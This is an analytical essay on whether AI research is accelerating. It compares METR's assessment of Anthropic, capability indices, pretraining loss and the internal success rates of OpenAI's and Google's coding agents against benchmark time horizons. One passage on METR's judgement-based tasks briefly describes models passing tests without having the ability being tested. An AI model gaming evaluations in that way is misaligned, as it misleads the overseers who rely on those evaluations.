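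Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, produced a jump of this kind. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an online analysis of the model, discusses ratios from Anthropic's index. Progress sped up by a factor of 1.86 if the break came at Claude Opus 4.5, and by a factor of 4.28 if it came at Opus 4.6. The second figure depends almost entirely on the large step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview about two months later.

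Unreleased models help show whether that step was a single event. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a jump at Mythos followed by the old rate of progress. When METR added recent internal models, the estimate rose only from about 1.7 to 1.9, but the later points made a single jump less plausible. This evidence for a lasting change of pace is the best available but also the hardest to check, because outsiders cannot test the internal models.

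Adding unreleased models also requires care with dates. If a chart dated older models by their release and the newest ones by when the company finished them, the recent part would look too steep. If companies usually released models three months after finishing them, a year of steady progress would appear to take nine months, a speed-up of a third.

An internal model can also be better at its intended work than its index score suggests. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that an unreleased Anthropic model scored only 1.5 AECI points above Claude Mythos 5, about a month's progress, but made a big gain on a test of how well it could stand in for Anthropic's researchers.

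### The redacted evidence and the conclusions drawn from it

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on removed material. It also says that some of this material had several plausible interpretations. Readers can evaluate the AECI result themselves, but they have to trust METR's judgement on much of the rest.

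This affects claims about the cause of the acceleration more than the estimate of its pace. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI's help with research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. But a steeper line on an index could come from better algorithms, more staff or a change in training methods, and readers cannot separate these causes using the published scores.

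News reports also made the claim broader than METR did. Chan and Huamani (2026) began their Associated Press report, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, by saying that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's estimate concerns "well specified tasks", which have clear goals and answers, so it doesn't establish that the models are improving twice as fast at work without a clear measure of success.

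The ratio matters because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold at twice the earlier pace, and an estimate of 1.9 with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 does not show which side of 2 the true figure is on. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, says that to cross the threshold, progress must be twice as fast as its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI must plausibly be the cause. She concludes from METR's report that Anthropic has already crossed it. Cotra works at METR, but she did not take part in the assessment or see the removed evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says more cautiously that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

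Cotra also estimates how much AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers. Growth in training compute has not sped up, so she reasons that algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Experiments need computing power as well as researchers' time. In a simple model where the two matter equally, the speed-up in researchers' work must be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or four to nine times. She raises this to about ten because each new improvement is harder to find than the last. Squaring magnifies any error in the index. If algorithms were improving only 1.5 times as fast, squaring would put the speed-up in researchers' work at 2.25 times.

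### Google DeepMind, OpenAI and what can be compared

Google DeepMind said its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate even though AI wrote most of the company's production code, the news site Decrypt reported in October 2026. Its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

This does not contradict METR's result, because one company can speed up while another continues at the same pace. The two indices also rely on different internal tests. If Google DeepMind's index gave more weight to abilities that improve slowly, the same models could show a steady line on that index and a bend on AECI. Running both companies' models on the same tests would settle whether their pace differs.

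In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released a different kind of series: the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. Pachocki proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on loss, and not go past each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. In reply, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026).

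His main objection is that loss misses everything a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches it to solve problems and write programs. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the essay, gives his figures for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
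| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 is 15.5 points higher on the index. GPT-4.5 has by far the lowest loss of the four but is 12 points below o3. Three versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly the same loss scored 130, 133 and 140. So the index can accelerate while loss falls steadily. Kaplan adds that companies could change the loss figure by arranging their training differently, and that a limit on loss might push them towards more reinforcement learning, which could be riskier.

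The series allow different comparisons:

| Measure | Sound comparison | Unsound comparison |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | Models from different companies | A model's ECI with its AECI |
| AECI | Models within Anthropic's data | AECI points with points on Google DeepMind's index |
| Google DeepMind's index | The company's recent pace with its earlier pace | Its level with another company's |
| Pretraining loss | The slopes of two companies' curves | Their loss values, since each company uses its own code as the test text |

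Epoch AI also publishes versions of its index for single fields, such as mathematics. Its *Domain-specific ECI* warns that these can't show which field has improved fastest over the long term, because Epoch AI scales them all to rise at the same overall pace as the general index.

A ratio of slopes has no units, so readers can compare METR's 1.9 with Epoch AI's figure of almost 2 for 2024. Multiplying the two would not give a valid total speed-up of nearly four, because Epoch AI's figure describes the best public models from all companies, while METR's describes one company's models on mostly private tests. When METR included all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4. This figure is more relevant to whether AI as a whole has sped up since October 2025, and it suggests a smaller change than the one in 2024.

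## Benchmark horizons compared with work inside AI companies

Time horizons and capability indices come from tests that researchers built to measure models. AI companies can also track how agents perform on real work their own staff give them, and OpenAI and Google started publishing such figures in autumn 2026. The figures suggest that the tasks agents can reliably finish on their own are much shorter than the benchmark charts imply. On 21 November the technology writer Ramez Naam concluded that the most influential charts in AI are wrong.

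### What OpenAI counted

*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 November, covers the coding agents that the company's researchers use in their daily work. The table shows the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The last column converts the change into odds.

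| Estimated human time | March | October | Rise in the odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 2.9 times |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 3.6 times |

METR times people on most of its tasks, but OpenAI only estimates how long a person would need. An earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), describes the company's September method. An AI classifier judged whether agents had done what researchers asked, and OpenAI left out cases with an uncertain outcome. The company updated its method for the November comparison, so the new figures are not a continuation of the September curves.

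Leaving out unclear results can make a published success rate very inaccurate. If 100 tasks produce 37 clear successes, 43 clear failures and 20 unclear results, the published rate is 37 out of 80, or 46 per cent. The true rate could be anywhere from 37 to 57 per cent, depending on how many of the unclear results were successes.

The published share also excludes successes that needed help. In the September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention, so counting them more than doubles the success rate. The news summary *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) misses this distinction. It reports that agents fail 75 per cent of complex inference coding tasks, but OpenAI estimates that they complete 25 per cent of them unaided.

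OpenAI also announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The announcement is compatible with a 35 per cent success rate on tasks of four to eight hours, because the system is supervised and only has to complete some of the longer tasks.

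### Which tasks researchers delegate

Agents' success depends heavily on the kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded unaided 79 per cent of the time when they monitored training runs for problems, and 25 per cent of the time when they wrote code to run finished models and serve them to users.

The average success rate can therefore change even if the agents don't. It is 52 per cent if researchers delegate equal numbers of these two kinds of task, and 68 per cent if four in five tasks are monitoring. OpenAI's September report found that monitoring was one of the uses that had grown most since January, which would raise the average. It also found that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks, which would lower it. Sorting tasks by length removes some of this effect, but a three-hour monitoring job and a three-hour coding job still fall in the same band.

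According to EconoTimes, the median researcher's daily use of the agents was also growing fast, reaching $2,400 at list prices in October, 62 per cent more than in September. People who use a tool that much more are probably giving it different work. OpenAI warns that its figures do not isolate changes in capability.

### Naam's comparison

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the internal figures with what benchmarks would predict. He uses the 80% horizon, the task length at which a model should succeed four times in five. For each company, he gives an internal horizon, a benchmark horizon for the same models, and the ratio between them.

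OpenAI's two bands allow a rough estimate of its internal horizon. The midpoints of the bands on a logarithmic scale are about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, one doubling apart. In October, the log-odds of success were −0.16 in the shorter band and −0.62 in the longer one. If the same linear trend holds for shorter tasks, the horizon is 2 hours 13 minutes at 50% success and about 16 minutes at 80%. Naam's ratios imply a similar 80% horizon for OpenAI, about 12 minutes, and one of about 9 minutes for Google.

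The benchmark horizon is harder to get, because METR had no reliable measurements above 16 hours between May and November 2026. Naam uses estimates based on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Among models that have both an index score and a METR horizon, the logarithm of the horizon rises roughly linearly with the index score. A forecaster can use that line to estimate a newer model's horizon from its index score alone. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded to about one doubling of the horizon. GPT-5 scores 150 and had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, so by this rule a model scoring 170 would have an 80% horizon four doublings longer, or 6 hours 40 minutes.

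Naam gives several ratios between forecast and internal horizons:

| Forecast, at 80% success | Compared with OpenAI's internal horizon | Compared with Google's |
|---|---|---|
| Index-based estimate for matching models | 33 times | 41 times |
| Index-based estimate for the best model on 1 September (26.7 hours) | 133 times | 177 times |
| The original AI 2027 scenario | 111 times | 114 times |

If the internal horizons are the same in the top two rows, the estimates for matching models are roughly 6.6 hours for OpenAI and 6.2 hours for Google. The AI 2027 ratios provide little information because that scenario's curve was already well ahead of METR's measurements by the end of 2025.

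Naam took Google's internal data from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon. Google's safety report on the model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), supports the general picture. It finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although parts of the work are becoming automated while humans remain involved. Decrypt reported that about 88 per cent of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a person to steer or contribute.

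### Three objections and a difference in hours

One of the three objections Naam lists to his own argument is that the index may be the wrong way to convert benchmark results into hours. To remove a 33-fold gap, the conversion would have to be off by five doublings, or about 25 index points. That is roughly the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5, which is too large an error to result from a badly fitted line.

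METR's newer measurements provide a check that doesn't depend on the index. They put GPT-6 Astra's horizon, presumably its 50% horizon, at about a working week. In METR's original study, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% ones, which would make GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon about 7 to 10 hours. The 6.6-hour estimate for OpenAI's models fits that fairly well, but the 26.7-hour estimate doesn't, because it implies a 50% horizon of 107 to 160 hours. Another model may have had a horizon that long, but the ratios of 33 and 41 are safer to quote than 133 and 177.

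Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies. Cotra quotes Anthropic's stock-market filing, which says the company "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Anthropic's position could affect the ratio of 133, but not the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare OpenAI's and Google's models with themselves. Even if Anthropic's agents had an internal horizon of two hours, ten times as long as OpenAI's, the benchmark estimate of 26.7 hours would still be 13 times as long. Anthropic has not published comparable data, and it heavily redacted METR's report on its research. Naam calls this irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress.

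The objection about impossible tasks is stronger. Benchmark makers try to remove tasks that nobody can complete, while a researcher may ask an agent to find a bug that does not exist or to make an unworkable idea work. Such tasks lower an 80% horizon especially sharply. If 20 per cent of OpenAI's delegated tasks were impossible, the agents' October success rates on the rest would be 57.5 and 44 per cent. The same calculation then gives an 80% horizon of about 44 minutes instead of 16.

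But impossible tasks alone can't explain the whole gap. Agents completed 35 per cent of all tasks in the four-to-eight-hour band. For them to have succeeded on 80 per cent of the possible ones, more than half of the tasks in that band would have to be impossible. It is hard to believe that OpenAI's researchers choose so many impossible tasks.

METR and OpenAI may have estimated task times for different kinds of people, and adjusting for this may be the largest correction to the 33-fold gap. Nobody can interpret that gap without knowing whose time each estimated. METR's ratings describe how long tasks take newcomers to a project, who took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers in METR's small comparison. OpenAI's estimates may describe a researcher who already knows the project. If so, a 12-minute task at OpenAI could take one to three and a half hours on METR's scale, and the gap would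 shrink to somewhere between 2-fold and 7-fold. That range is rough, and OpenAI's classifier may have estimated times for a less experienced person.

The internal horizons of 9 and 12 minutes may also be sensitive to small changes in success rate. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's own tasks hardly get more difficult between 2 and 30 minutes in length. If that is also true of delegated work, a small change in success rate could move an 80% horizon from 2 minutes to 30. A benchmark horizon of 6.6 hours is about 200 times the first figure and 13 times the second.

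### The gap in level and the gap in growth

A gap in level means that a model's horizon is shorter at work than on a benchmark. There is good evidence for such a gap, though its size is uncertain. At 50 per cent success, OpenAI's October data give a horizon of a little over two hours, compared with about 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra on METR's tasks. The ratio is about 18, before any correction for differences in whose working time the hours refer to.

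Naam also says the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predict. The two bands for March and October show something similar, but only at 80 per cent:

| OpenAI's internal horizon | March | October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6 times |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

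Growth of 2.6 times in seven months means a doubling about every five months. METR's latest benchmark doubling time is 3.6 months, which would have given growth of about 3.8 times over the same seven months. Internal progress at 50 per cent success was therefore fast, but somewhat slower than benchmark progress.

The 80% row looks almost flat because success fell less steeply with task length in October than in March. The agents improved more on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones, so extending the line back to very short tasks shows little gain. A small change in the data would alter this result. If the March figure for the longer band had been 15 per cent instead of 13, the March horizon would have been under 6 minutes and would have grown almost threefold since then. Random errors in the estimated task lengths would also flatten the curves and make the 80% horizons too short.

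The data therefore support a large difference in level and perhaps a modest one in growth, but not a precise estimate of either, especially since researchers were changing what they delegated. Naam's figures for Google compare only levels, so they can't show whether its agents' horizon at work is growing more slowly than benchmarks suggest.

### Tidy tasks and whole-work scoring

METR designs its tasks to be self-contained and clearly specified, with criteria that a program can check. This makes the test fair to people and models, because neither needs to know anything beyond the instructions. But most work depends on earlier conversations, unwritten habits and familiarity with the code. METR calls its tasks "cleaner" than most paid work, and its original study found that agents did worse on messier tasks.

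Automatic scoring can confirm that code does what it should, but the person responsible for a project also cares whether others can read and maintain it. METR found that agents perform substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when it is scored automatically.

The tasks for that comparison came from open-source software projects. METR's *Research Update* (2025) explains that researchers restored each project to its state before a human developer made the change. They installed and tested everything the agent would need, so it could begin work immediately. They also judged that the written requests did not leave out information only the developers had, since the developers discuss everything in public and document their code well. Missing software or private conversations are therefore unlikely to explain much of the drop.

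A hypothetical example shows how such a drop affects a time horizon. Suppose an agent's code passes the tests 70% of the time, is adequately documented 80% of the time and follows the project's conventions 80% of the time. If these are independent, the code meets all three standards 45% of the time. Even if it always passed the tests, it would be acceptable only 64% of the time, so the agent would have no 80% time horizon at any task length until its documentation or adherence to conventions improved.

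Tests of AI research have a similar problem. METR (July 2026) notes that most benchmarks for improving training algorithms report no human baseline, or only one at 8 or 40 hours, and that agents could plausibly find good solutions to "textbook" or "toy" problems without being able to improve the highly optimised methods that leading companies use.

Agents sometimes outperform their benchmark horizons on real projects. METR (2026) reported in June that agents inside AI companies complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress is easy to verify. Its examples are rewriting existing software, finding security holes and making programs faster. The same agents were much weaker at work that required strategic judgement or anticipating an adversary. Cotra describes agents that wrote a web browser and a C compiler, projects that would take a person working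 alone many weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than the agents' measured horizons would have suggested. Ease of checking therefore seems to matter more than whether a task comes from a benchmark or an employer.

### METR's tasks that call for judgement

For the November update, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that no program can score. Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. This task requires deciding what is worth measuring and foreseeing how a model might pass without having the ability being tested. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments, and METR compared their performance with people's.

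METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than humans at scoring the arguments. But the evaluation designs had improved. METR rated the work of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Since METR found none of the designs useful, either a design can meet the bar without being useful to METR, or the two findings rest on different judgements.

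These verdicts come from professional evaluation designers, who are good judges of quality but also a small group with shared tastes. The grades show that models got better at designing evaluations over the year, but they can't give a doubling time because grades such as "borderline" have no fixed distance between them. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on tasks of this kind to remain hard to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results, though he thinks much more work is needed.

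In *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, Todd (2026) argues that people who cite such results confuse AI being worse at something with AI improving slowly at it. He thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on work that is harder to check, although he allows that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average. METR's grades fit that view, but they also fit slow progress, because nobody knows how far "borderline" is from "useful".

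### Using a trend when its level is wrong

If horizons at work were growing as fast as benchmark horizons, the gap between them would amount to a constant delay. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which take 18 months at 3.6 months per doubling. Agents would therefore do at work in spring 2028 what the benchmark charts implied for autumn 2026. This delay is close to Todd's estimate of a couple of years. On this reading, Naam is right that people should not take the hours on the axis literally, but the charts could still be a good guide to the pace of change.

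The delay grows if horizons double more slowly at work than on benchmarks. If they double every 5 months at work and every 3.6 months on benchmarks, the ratio of the benchmark horizon to the work horizon nearly doubles each year. A company can check for this in its own records by tracking the same kinds of task for a year or more, using the same definition of success, and comparing the trend with the benchmark trend over that period.

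For the near future, the starting level matters more than the growth rate. OpenAI's internal 50% horizon was a little over two hours in October 2026, about four doublings short of 40 hours. It would reach 40 hours around January 2028 at the benchmark pace, or around July 2028 at the slower internal pace. Someone who took the starting level from METR's chart would think that agents had already reached 40 hours. Neither date applies to work such as designing evaluations, because nobody yet has a series of measurements for it to extrapolate from.
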